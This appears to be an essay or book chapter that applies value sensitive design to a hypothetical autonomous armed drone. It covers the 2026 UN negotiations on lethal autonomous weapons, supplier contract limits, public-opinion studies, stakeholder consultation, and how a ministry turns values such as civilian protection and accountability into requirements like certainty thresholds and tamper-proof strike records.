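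Several delegations saw a loophole here. In the United Nations transcript, Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's assessment of the targets gets less reliable the longer and further the weapon travels. Suppose an officer marks four tanks under some trees, and the drone takes twelve minutes to reach them. By then two have left and an armoured ambulance has pulled in. The officer determined the group, so the exception may apply, although the drone now has to identify which vehicles she marked. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred the phrase "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had picked every member. The chair explained who must determine the group, but not how long before the strike they can do so.

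### The clause on control and judgement

States disputed the words "human control" themselves. Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the American delegation rejected them at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". "Control" stayed in the text, but both the chair and Türkiye's delegate described the clause as about "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". Read literally, that phrase means software could provide the control as long as a person provided the judgement. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had strongly recommended linking "human" to both nouns. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the adopted text as affirming human control.

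The drafts listed measures to put this control into practice, and the staff compare those in the December version with their own six conditions. Both lists limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The ministry is stricter on two points. It requires a new human order for each attack, while the December draft let states decide how many engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously. It also requires that a person be able to call off a strike, but the draft would have allowed a weapon that deactivates or destroys itself instead.

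Under the draft, a weapon must not significantly change the parameters of its mission without human involvement, for example by learning during the mission. The staff's list lacks this measure. The drone does not learn in flight, but the specification does not forbid a future version from doing so, so the staff add the rule.

States in the consensus also read the clause differently. Türkiye joined on the understanding that "must" only reflects duties each state already has, and that the references to control create no new legal standard. Its delegate added that nobody should read those references as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The ministry's adviser can therefore cite the text as evidence of what states were willing to accept in 2026, but not as a source of new duties. A commentary in Articles of War, *How the UN Bought Time for the World to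 Understand Autonomous Weapons*, finds that the report "does little more than reiterate" existing humanitarian law.

### What the deletions mean for a designer

Value sensitive design depends on raising moral questions before anyone builds the weapon, so the missing reference to design and development matters most to people who use the method. The December draft would have had states take each prohibition and measure into account from the start. Without that sentence, the adopted rules apply mainly to use, when the camera, screen and radio link are already fixed and a commander can only work with what they allow. Roff and Moyes relied on someone outside the project to insist on human control, and the UN text now gives outsiders less basis for doing so.

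Engineers use "traceability" to mean that someone can reconstruct which readings and settings led to a strike. This differs from the philosophers' condition of tracing, but an investigator who cannot reconstruct a strike will also struggle to show who should have foreseen it. A designer who wants a system to keep detailed records can no longer cite an agreed international text that calls for them.

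According to the chair, some delegations opposed the clause on predictability and traceability because they did not regard these words as agreed terms of humanitarian law, or did not think that everyone understood them in the same way. The objection has some merit, since engineers could well disagree about whether software that highlights part of an image has explained its choice. However, negotiators can define a vague term, and the chair had already added clarifications before the clause was removed.

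Removing the reference to ethics narrows the text to what the law requires. If the drone is lawful but people who live along the road find it intolerable, the adopted elements give them no grounds to complain.

These deletions did not abolish any existing duty, because the drafts had never been binding. The adopted text also still addresses some of the same concerns. The chair, presenting it to delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, said it contains measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life. He said these measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use of the weapon and its expected effects in different circumstances. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit has probably survived as well, since Türkiye's delegate still referred to the paragraph with that number a few hours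 before the adoption. Such a ban would very likely rule out a wholly unpredictable weapon. However, states lost a separate, explicit commitment to make these weapons predictable and to be able to account for what they do.

The staff therefore put predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability on the ministry's own list of requirements. They will have to define the four terms themselves.

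### The Review Conference in November

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop" instead, as Yeni Şafak reports from Swiss public radio and television.

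Under the new mandate, a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, and a binding protocol remains possible, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

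The previous mandate called only for elements of an instrument, so a mandate to elaborate a whole one is some progress. But the parties decide by consensus, so the governments that kept out the word "negotiate" can also keep out "binding" in 2028. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 mine ban, but the major military powers could then stay out.

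No new rule will therefore bind the ministry for at least the next two years or so, and it may have to order the drone in that time. A protocol could then arrive while the drone is in service. The adviser recommends designing for the strictest version with a realistic chance of being adopted, which she takes to be the ICRC's. Adding a wider camera view to a finished aircraft would be expensive, though changing a target profile or a launch rule later might be cheap.

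### Why governments disagree

The level of support for new rules depends on what is counted. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. The Guardian counted more than 100 states in favour of a new treaty. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with many drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution, with 6 against and 7 abstaining (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). That resolution made a milder request, that states complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

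The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. It adds that fixed standards would hamper its forces against enemies who ignore them, and that people remain accountable in any case. Russia also sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate told the other parties in September that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, that human control over them is important, and that each state should choose its own form of control.

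At the same meeting, Austria, speaking for the other side, warned that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law and that the technology was moving too fast for another round of discussion. Bangladesh appealed to self-interest, arguing that states limit weapons when limits serve their security better than the weapons do, and that waiting would let the technology overtake what states had already agreed.

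China's statement was harder to classify because it did not commit China to supporting or blocking a treaty. China welcomed the report and supported the continuous development of rules within the convention, through a mandate that all parties could accept.

Campaigners wanted much more. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, because armed forces were reportedly already testing and deploying such weapons. The organisations expect that without a mandate for a treaty, talks will stall while the weapons spread. The UN human rights office added that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain them.

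The two sides differ less about control itself than this suggests. The United States rejects a single standard for every weapon. Articles of War gives the example of a system defending against drones, which may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. Most supporters of a treaty could agree, and the phrase "context-appropriate" in the December draft allows for such differences. The two sides mainly disagree about who decides what the context requires. The United States and Russia want to decide for themselves, while Austria wants a common rule that others can hold them to. The objection that a standard of control would force operators into constant manual operation applies only to a rigid standard, which the draft did not contain.

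The American argument about enemies who ignore the rules is stronger. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and an outsider can verify a range limit much more easily than the quality of an officer's judgement. Still, armed forces already follow many rules that some of their enemies break.

### The American directive

National policy fills part of the gap. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current version, which Sari (2026) cites in a comparison of definitions, dates from 25 January 2023. In May 2026, Articles of War still described the directive as the foundation of the American approach. The American delegation again sought flexibility on human judgement at the September talks, so the standard has evidently not changed in substance.

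The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" open. How much judgement is enough depends on the weapon, the mission, the setting and even the particular function within a weapon. The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz repeatedly had to explain. It does require verification, realistic testing and legal reviews, and weapons must be designed from the outset to allow for human judgement. In this respect the Pentagon's directive is more demanding than the UN text that American diplomats helped to shorten.

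But a directive is internal to one department, which can rewrite it without consulting other states. The open standard can also weaken under pressure. Articles of War points to Israel's Lavender system, which proposed so many people as targets in Gaza that operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each, though it acknowledges that Israel's systems and rules differ from American ones. Lavender is also a decision-support system, so a person formally approved each strike, and such approval could be passed off as human judgement.

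The ministry's drone would probably satisfy the standard both beside the road and on the closed plain. The version that the staff dropped, in which the drone attacks unless an officer stops it, might also satisfy the standard if officials considered that level of judgement appropriate. The directive would therefore not have forced the ministry to drop that version. It does not bind the ministry's country anyway, but American policy influences the doctrine of allied forces, and the army may have to operate alongside those forces.

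### A limit set by the supplier

A company can also restrict what an army does with its products. In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, came into conflict with the Pentagon over such restrictions. According to Articles of War, the Pentagon resisted additional contract restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and insisted on access for "any lawful use". The Pentagon's subsequent agreement with OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

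A contract that permits "any lawful use" allows fully autonomous weapons wherever they can comply with the general law of war, because no treaty bans them as such. A reference to existing policy is narrower, but how much it protects depends on whether the contract fixes the policy as of the date of signature or follows later changes.

A supplier can write a limit into a contract within weeks, while diplomats have discussed limits for more than a decade. The supplier also knows better than most buyers where its software fails, and according to Miller it shares responsibility for what the weapon does. But its limit binds only its customers, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go to a competitor. Another objection is that voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly, but few people have any democratic say in a company's terms of sale.

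In the ministry's case, the firm that offers the recognition software will license it only if an officer orders each attack. The army objects to a private company deciding how it fights. The adviser points out that the ministry already has the same rule, so accepting the clause would change nothing today. She worries more that the ministry could change suppliers in five years and lose the clause along with the contract. The minister signs the licence and also issues the rule as a regulation, which only a minister can change, and only after informing parliament.

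## Finding out whose values are at stake and what they are

The minister has issued a regulation and signed a supplier's licence, but so far only officials, officers and engineers have shaped the drone. Nobody has consulted the people who would have to work with it or live near it. Value sensitive design includes such people through its conceptual and empirical investigations, in which designers list the people a technology affects, define the values at stake and ask people about them. Designers then compare what people say with what they choose when they have to make trade-offs.

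### Drawing up the list

The staff imagine a single strike and ask who gives the orders, who reads the data, who is nearby and who deals with the consequences.

| Group | Relation to the drone | What may matter to them | How the staff can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who supervise it | Direct | Time to think, a clear picture, fair treatment after a mistake | Interviews, observation in exercises |
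| Commanders who order a launch | Direct | Success, lawful orders, their soldiers' lives | Interviews |
| Investigators of a strike | Direct, through its records | Complete records that nobody has altered | Interviews with military police and prosecutors |
| Soldiers on the ground nearby | Indirect | Quick help, no attack on their own vehicles | Interviews |
| People who live or work near the road | Indirect | Safety, freedom to travel and farm | Interviews in peacetime |
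| People who flee along it in wartime | Indirect | Safety, a way to show that they are harmless | Nobody knows who they will be |
| Crews of armoured ambulances | Indirect | Recognition of their protected status | Interviews with the army's own medics |
| Enemy vehicle crews | Indirect | Their lives, a chance to surrender | No access |
| Citizens in whose name the army fights | Indirect | Security, a clear conscience, cost | Surveys |

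Enemy crews count as indirect stakeholders, although they stand to lose the most.

Investigators are easy to forget because their work begins after an attack. The staff consult them at this stage because, after a disputed strike, nobody can go back and record what was missed.

Boshuijzen-van Burken warns that designers who define some uses as not "autonomous" early on may no longer treat the people involved in those uses as stakeholders. For example, an official who preferred a definition based on use, which would class the ministry's drone as remotely controlled, could have argued that there was no need to ask anyone about autonomy.

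### Defining values and choosing a method

A word like "safety" is too broad for a design or a questionnaire. To the army it means its soldiers survive, and to a bus driver it means the drone does not attack the bus. A longer pause before each strike makes the driver safer but may leave the soldiers exposed for longer. The staff therefore write down whose safety they mean and what threatens it. They also have to decide whether any value overrides all the others.

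Designers can then study people's values in many ways. Boshuijzen-van Burken reproduces a list of 17 methods by Friedman and a co-writer, including interviews, observation and trials of prototypes. Pekarev, a researcher at the Estonian Military Academy, held six focus groups with 53 people to learn what the public thinks of autonomous weapons. People in a focus group can raise concerns the researcher had not thought of. A fixed questionnaire limits them to topics the researcher has chosen, but the answers are easier to compare.

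### What soldiers and civilians feared

*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports two experiments, one with military personnel of the Dutch Ministry of Defence and one with civilians. The researchers selected nine values beforehand from the literature, a short online survey and expert interviews: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. Participants read about a vehicle approaching a supply convoy at high speed in a conflict area. The researchers varied the story to compare an autonomous weapon with a human-operated drone, and they randomized the order of scenarios and questions.

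Both groups were more anxious about the autonomous weapon and thought it showed less respect for the dignity of human life. Participants also attributed more ability to think and plan to the autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone, according to EuroISME, a European society for military ethics, in its summary of a book on the same research.

The samples were not representative, so the results do not show how common these views are among soldiers or the public. The comparison between the two weapons is more reliable because the experiments were designed to make it. However, it may not apply to the ministry's drone, because Verdiesen and colleagues define an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can stop after launch, whereas the ministry's officer can call off a strike.

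Boshuijzen-van Burken adds that soldiers and civilians may not have judged the same situation, because a fast-approaching vehicle may immediately remind soldiers of danger they have experienced, while many civilians will find the scene remote. She also points out that some of the nine words are not values. Anxiety, for example, is a feeling that may indicate a threat to something people value. Engineers who set out to reduce it could make the drone quieter, which would calm people on the road without making them safer.

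### What twelve experts preferred

People may never have had to defend the opinions they give in a questionnaire. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) therefore had experts discuss their values and rank the same options before and after the discussion. They invited 33 people, 14 responded, and 12 gave usable answers. The participants included researchers, policymakers and people from industry and the Dutch defence ministry, but only about one in twelve came from a non-governmental organisation.

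In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres from them. The experts ranked six options:

- A: it recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them;
- B: it recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack;
- C: it recognises the weapons and attacks automatically;
- D: it also identifies three people by their faces as members of an opposing group, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically;
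- E: it makes the same identification and asks a commander for permission;
- F: none of these is acceptable.

Each expert wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of every option, then ranked the options. During an online session, they marked the values each option would promote or threaten, discussed them and ranked the options again. The combined ranking from most to least acceptable was A, B, E, C, D, F before the discussion. After it, C and D had swapped places.

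Verdiesen and Dignum take the switch between C and D as a sign that discussion changes preferences, sometimes without people noticing, because most participants said they had not meant to change anything. The evidence is weak because, with only twelve people, a few small changes could reverse two neighbouring options, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion.

The part of the ranking that stayed the same is more useful to the ministry. Both times, the experts preferred a warning to any attack and preferred asking permission to attacking automatically. They also ranked B above E, so the extra identification did not make a request for permission more acceptable. An expert in computer vision and military participants without that expertise agreed that reliability mattered, but the expert considered 99% confidence too uncertain, while the military participants took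 the figure as a sign of greater reliability.

Participants also named values missing from the researchers' list, including distinction, precaution and the mental health of the troops. Verdiesen and Dignum expect that laypeople might have chosen differently. They also doubt that such a discussion can lead opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons to understand each other.

### What Australians chose on a budget

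People can easily call every value important when they don't have to choose between them. A participatory value evaluation puts them in the position of a decision-maker who has a list of options and too little money for all of them. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, used this method with 1,980 Australians from an online panel between March and May 2023, and weighted the answers to match the population's age, gender and education. The Australian government funded the research through a defence research centre.

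A group of engineers, scholars and representatives of non-governmental organisations had suggested the values and features. *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit et al., 2023) reports that the preparatory sessions revealed a general concern for the environment and for geopolitical and economic stability. This may explain why participants could fit a bomb-dropping drone with a clasp for spreading seeds.

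The participants first improved an unmanned submarine that detonates mines by itself when it has identified them with 99% certainty. They could add human control, sensors, batteries or parts from Australia and its allies. On human control, 31% left the submarine fully autonomous, and 61% wanted it to require human permission when its certainty was below 99%. Only 7% wanted it to require permission every time, including 1% who also wanted hourly monitoring.

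They then chose features for a drone that finds and bombs targets by itself and hits the intended target 98% of the time. Their budget again covered about a quarter of the options.

| Feature of the drone | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
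| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

Human-assisted decision making, at 28%, was about as popular as the average feature, although the features did not all cost the same. The shares add up to 193%, so participants chose about two features each, and a share of 28% does not necessarily mean that few people care about human control. Geographical restriction is arguably a form of human control too, since many accounts of human control include limits on where a weapon may operate.

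Before designing anything, participants answered a direct question about autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues count 33% as opposed, and compare these answers with the participants' later choices for the drone, using a statistical analysis that sorted participants into three groups by those choices. In the largest group, with 58% of participants, nobody chose human-assisted decision making, yet 30% had said they opposed such technologies. In the group where almost everyone chose it, 42% had said they were opposed. Multiplying each group's size by its share of opponents suggests that about half of all opponents were in the group that never chose human assistance.

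Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that public opinion is more nuanced than a direct question suggests. Another explanation is that the task did not let anyone reject the drone. Opponents who had to improve it might rather have a camera that could prove a war crime than an officer who approves the bombing. Some participants did regard errors as a reason not to use the drone at all, and wanted recordings so that someone could be held to account. The choices show what people would add to an existing weapon, but not whether they would accept it.

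Participants also cited the setting in their written reasons. Many wanted less human control deep underwater, where few people could be harmed, and more where a drone carried bombs over populated areas. Of those who had left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% chose human assistance for the drone. The two tasks differed in format and options as well as setting, so the numbers alone don't show how much of the change was due to the risk to people.

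Those reasons also revealed a misunderstanding. The researchers had included video recordings mainly to represent accountability, but many participants wanted them for checking hits, settling disputes or improving the drone. When the ministry's staff interview investigators and engineers, they also find that the two groups want recordings for different reasons. The engineers want to keep only the recordings that show recognition errors, but the investigators want to keep all of them, because a correctly recognised vehicle may still have had a family standing beside it.

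### How the wording changes the answers

Surveys for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked about weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". According to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, these and several similar surveys found opposition. The Australian question also mentioned little or no human intervention, but it referred to "technologies" used in Australia's defence, and 54% of respondents were in favour.

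The difference may not come from the wording, because the surveys also covered different countries and years, and the Australian one took place a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to give different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the same sample.

The answer options can change the apparent result even when the wording stays the same. The Australian participants could choose between these:

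- They support developing the technologies (54%).
- They do not support it unless the technologies are better than humans at detecting and striking targets (25%).
- They do not support it even if the technologies are better (8%).
- They do not know (13%).

A campaigner could add the second and third figures and report that a third of Australians are opposed, while a manufacturer could add the first and second and report that 79% would accept weapons that outperform humans. Both sums are correct, but neither shows that a quarter of participants made their support depend on evidence. "Better" is also vague, since a weapon could hit more of its intended targets than a soldier and still select worse ones.

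Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mention two studies that used an abstract scenario to ask people the same broad question about the use of autonomous weapons and reached opposite findings. One possible reason is that people overstate a value's importance when they do not see the consequences of choosing it. The researchers also cite work that found the public misunderstands how armed forces use AI.

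The ministry's staff therefore prepare two versions of their survey. Half the respondents read about a drone that attacks armoured vehicles only on an officer's order, and the other half about an AI weapon that finds people to kill in vehicles. Both descriptions leave something out. If support differs widely between the halves, the ministry cannot cite either figure as the will of the people.

### People who cannot be consulted

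Better questions do not help if the people most exposed to the weapon are not there to answer them. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group reports that 104 people from 45 organisations attended a 2019 workshop on ethical AI in defence. They came from defence, other government agencies, industry, universities and civil society. This is a broad group by the standards of weapons development, but none of these categories is for people living where the weapons might be used.

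The staff can interview residents along the road while it is peaceful, but not enemy tank crews or the families who will later flee along it from somewhere else. For these groups they look for proxies, meaning people whose experience is similar enough to speak about the situation. The proxies are refugees from an earlier war, aid workers who drove through it, and their own army's tank crews.

The staff had expected an officer to recognise surrender when men climbed out of a tank with their hands up. The tank crews say that they might stay inside after giving up, because standing in the open under fire is more dangerous. An officer looking for raised hands would then not know that they had surrendered. The refugees add that people driving at night often turn off their lights to avoid attack, which makes them look suspicious.

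Proxies can therefore correct a designer's mistakes about the facts. They are less reliable on values, since someone who survived one war may weigh risks differently from someone living through the next. The ministry's own crews also have an interest in a drone that destroys enemy tanks before the crews meet them. Above all, a proxy cannot consent for anyone else, and a refugee who says the drone sounds acceptable does not give the ministry permission to endanger a different family. So the staff use the interviews to find dangers and objections, and do not count a proxy's approval as a reason to go ahead.

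### Secrecy and the need for several rounds

Many people the staff could consult may not know enough about the drone to comment on it, because of the military and commercial secrecy that Roff warned about. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests discussing hypothetical cases, or holding separate discussions so that classified information does not pass between groups.

Both methods have drawbacks. A hypothetical drone may lack the defect that would worry people about the real one, such as poor recognition at dusk. Separate discussions protect the secret, but a farmer and an officer who never meet cannot question each other's assumptions. The staff decide to tell residents what kinds of mistake the drone makes and how often, without explaining how its sensors work. The army agrees only after it removes the figures for bad weather, which an enemy could exploit. Residents who travel in fog therefore cannot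 judge their risk.

Controversy also affects who takes part. Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that soldiers and pressure groups may avoid joint meetings for fear of how others will label them, and that strong opponents are often louder than an almost silent majority. Inviting whoever wants to come would therefore give a distorted picture of stakeholders' values.

Repeating the investigations can correct some of this. Designers can show people a revised version and invite groups they missed. But buying weapons takes years, and the people who studied the values may have moved to other jobs by the time the engineers need a second round. Another round also does not reach absent people. Survivors of a strike could eventually be heard, but only after the drone had harmed them. The staff schedule one round before the engineers fix the camera and screen, and another when a prototype exists. They also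 make a named office responsible for both, so the work does not depend on one employee.

### Why a majority cannot settle the matter

Suppose the ministry reached everyone and 80% approved of using the drone near the road because it would spare their soldiers. The remaining 20% might include most of the people who live there. Boshuijzen-van Burken cites Jacobs and Huldtgren's argument that value sensitive design cannot distinguish a moral value from a preference without an explicit ethical commitment. The designers may then follow the majority and severely harm a minority.

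Research on civilian drones has the same difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Trusting the Sky*, asked experts which values matter for public acceptance of drones in cities, and cautions that these values may not be normative in themselves. They show what people need before they will accept a drone, whereas ethical acceptability concerns whether people should have to accept one.

The law sets a minimum that no survey can lower. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions protect a bus passenger even if most citizens would accept the passenger's death. Umbrello and colleagues go further and call an autonomous weapon ethical, in a pragmatic sense, if it follows the laws of war and the army's rules of engagement. Boshuijzen-van Burken accepts this as a minimum requirement but thinks it leaves out many moral choices. For instance, engineers must decide how certain the software has to be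 before it reports an armoured vehicle. The law does not specify this threshold, and lowering it to miss fewer tanks means reporting more tractors to the officer by mistake.

Public opinion may have a place in the law. The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, protects people under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Some opponents argue that fully autonomous weapons violate it, and cite public opposition from scientists, faith leaders and civil society organisations. Surveys are a poor way to prove this, because a small change in the question may change the answer and the clause does not specify which public counts. For example, a poll of the ministry's own citizens is little evidence of the moral views of the people its army fights.

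The staff respond by writing down some commitments before they read the survey results. No level of public support can justify removing the officer's order or treating people on the road as worth less than soldiers. Public opinion may influence questions with several defensible answers, such as whether to spend money on a longer flight time or a better camera. These commitments still come from the ministry, so a critic can reject them, but at least the ministry has to defend them openly.

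### The same value in different armies

Value sensitive design also assumes that some values are universal. Verdiesen and colleagues cite research that found surprisingly high agreement across cultures about which values matter most. Even if this is right, armed forces that agree on a value can still build different weapons.

One objection to a shared list of values is that it would give the appearance of common standards while letting each state decide whether it has met them. For example, one army may take accountability to mean that an independent prosecutor can examine every strike, and so build a drone that stores its recordings where the brigade cannot delete them. Another may take it to mean that a commander answers to a superior, and build a drone that sends the recordings only to headquarters. Both governments can truthfully declare that they designed for accountability. Close allies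 also train soldiers and interpret the law differently, and a buyer may use an imported weapon in ways its designers never considered.

The Australian study suggests that this can happen even within one country, since researchers and participants attached different values to the same camera. It also shows how circumstances influence priorities. Many participants wanted parts from Australia and its allies because they worried about supplies reaching a remote island continent, a concern that might not have occurred to people in a country close to allied manufacturers.

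The responses to the problem of absent people help only partly here. Proxies from another culture can point out a different meaning, but one refugee or liaison officer cannot speak for a whole society. Many states share legal duties but interpret them differently. Repeated discussions between allies can reveal a disagreement and sometimes settle it, provided they show each other their designs.

The objection is therefore strong against a universal design standard that only names values, but weaker against a ministry that designs for its own forces and explains what it means by each value. That ministry still has to explain itself to others once it fights alongside them or sells them weapons.

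An allied government now asks about buying the drone, and its officers say they value accountability too. When the staff ask who may see the recordings, the officers name the brigade commander. The ministry's own investigators would not accept this, because the commander may be the person under investigation. The staff replace the single word "accountability" on their list with a sentence: after every strike, someone outside the chain of command can find out who ordered it, what that person saw and what they could have done.

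## Turning values into design requirements

The staff have defined accountability in one sentence, but engineers need more specific requirements. Someone has to decide which data the ministry stores, for how long, and who may open the file. In value sensitive design, these decisions belong to the technical investigation, in which designers shift their focus from the people who hold values to the features that help or hinder those values. Boshuijzen-van Burken mentions electric cars, which were so quiet that they endangered pedestrians. Governments then required manufacturers to add an artificial sound, which turned the safety of a group that designers had overlooked into a requirement that manufacturers can build to and inspectors can measure.

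A well-intentioned feature can still fail some users. The video service Zoom lets users hide their room behind an artificial background, which helps people who would rather not show how they live. But the software relies on the contrast between a face and the room, and at the threshold its designers chose, the background also covered some darker-skinned users.

### The values hierarchy

In 2013, the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed that engineers use a values hierarchy to set out how a value leads to a design requirement (Delft Design for Values, 2018). Values are at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a rule about what to do or avoid, and a requirement is a property that someone can build and check. One of his examples is housing for hens, where animal welfare is a value, enough living space is a norm, and a minimum floor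 area per hen is a requirement.

In slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualising a value from specifying it. Conceptualising safety means explaining what it is in general, while specifying it means making it precise enough to guide decisions in one context, such as an armed drone near a road. A philosopher can do much of the conceptualising, but specifying requires people who know the road, the camera and the army.

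IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, uses autonomy as an example. Designers who want to support autonomy might adopt the norm of not steering users' decisions, and then require the software to show every available option with its pros and cons. The guide describes these steps as translation rather than deduction. A ten-minute search does not follow logically from the value of safety, and two careful teams could start from the same value and arrive at different numbers.

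Each step from value to norm to design requirement needs a justification. A norm has to be an appropriate response to its value, and the norms together have to be sufficient for it. Designers can apply the same two tests to the requirements under each norm. They can also check the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what each requirement is for. If nobody can answer, the requirement is superfluous or serves a purpose that nobody has admitted to. Someone who disagrees with the design can then point to the step they reject, although these checks don't prove that the design is right.

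### From civilian protection to a search window

The staff write out two chains.

| Value | Norm | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian protection: the drone does not kill or injure people on or near the road | Nobody searches an area on outdated information | A search beside the road starts only if a picture of the whole area is at most 5 minutes old, and ends after 10 minutes |
| | In doubt, nobody attacks | The drone presents only vehicles above a set level of certainty; silence from the officer counts as a refusal; an order lapses if the drone loses sight of the vehicle |
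| Accountability: after every strike, an outsider can find out who ordered it, what that person saw and what they could have done | An investigator can identify whoever set each limit | The record gives a name and a time for the target profile, the level of certainty, the area, the length of the search and the order to attack |
| | An investigator can find out what these people knew | The record contains the pictures, traffic counts and error figures they had, and everything on the officer's screen |
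| | Nobody under investigation controls the evidence | An office outside the brigade keeps a copy that the brigade cannot change or delete |

The ministry had already limited searches beside the road to ten minutes. The staff conclude that this limit is meant to keep officers from relying on outdated information about who is in the area. A short search that starts from an old picture would meet the limit, but officers would still be relying on outdated information. The staff therefore also require the picture to be no more than fifteen minutes old when the search ends.

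A recent picture of the area is not enough to protect civilians, because a bus can drive in a minute after the picture is taken. The staff therefore add a norm against attacking when in doubt. Additional Protocol I supports this norm by requiring an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. It applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.

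The protocol does not express doubt as a percentage, but the software needs a threshold. Suppose it estimates a probability *p* that a vehicle is armoured, and the ministry considers it *k* times as bad to present a civilian vehicle as a target as to overlook an armoured one. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) if the drone presents the vehicle and *p* if it does not. It should therefore present the vehicle only if

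*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

For *k* = 9 the threshold is 90%, and for *k* = 99 it is 99%. An engineer who sets it at 90% because that worked well in trials has in effect decided, perhaps without noticing, that presenting a tractor is nine times as bad as missing a tank. Boshuijzen-van Burken says values become particularly tangible in thresholds, and also in less obvious choices such as the number of sensors and battery life. The staff leave the choice of *k* to the minister rather than the software supplier, and he chooses 99.

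The formula depends on accurate probabilities, so about 99 in 100 of the vehicles that the software rates at 99% must be armoured. Only trials can confirm that. The formula also measures dead civilians and undamaged tanks on the same scale, which many people would reject. The staff accept this only because the threshold determines which vehicles an officer looks at, and the officer may still refuse to attack any of them.

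### From accountability to a record

Recording only names could make accountability worse. Suppose a drone destroys a tractor at dusk, and the file shows only that a captain ordered the launch. The captain would look guilty even if the supplier had known that the drone was unreliable at dusk and not told anyone. If the file also contains the error figures that the captain received, an investigator can see that the figures didn't cover dusk and ask the supplier why.

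Such records may also protect civilians. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports on a flight-simulation study in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from trusting the computer too much and performed better overall. Cummings also points to research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, and suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. The staff therefore require one name for each limit, although several people may have advised on it.

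The file can show what was on an officer's screen but not what the officer understood, so whoever orders a launch must write two sentences in their own words on why the area is suitable and what mistakes the drone tends to make. The staff also considered requiring a written reason before every strike, but the officer would then be typing when they should be watching. Boshuijzen-van Burken quotes a milder case of the same problem from Friedman and colleagues. A browser that asks about every cookie supports informed consent, but the constant questions make it largely unusable.

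### When requirements conflict

Engineers often cannot satisfy every value at once. Some ethicists call this moral overload, and regard it as a spur to invention.

The radio link is the ministry's hardest case. The minister has already accepted that jamming will stop the drone from attacking. But the enemy can also trace the signals to the officers who send them, so a link that protects families on the road may also get officers killed.

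| Way of settling a conflict | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Set a minimum for each value | One design reaches all the minimums | People disagree about the minimum, and it gives no guidance above that level |
| Trade one value against another | People can say how much of one is worth how much of the other | Those who lose may not be those who gain |
| Redefine a value or norm | The first wording demanded more than the value requires | The conflict disappears only on paper |
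| Find a new technical option | There is time and money to look for one | It brings costs and problems of its own |
| Abandon the project | No design reaches the minimums | Nobody dares to do it after spending the money |

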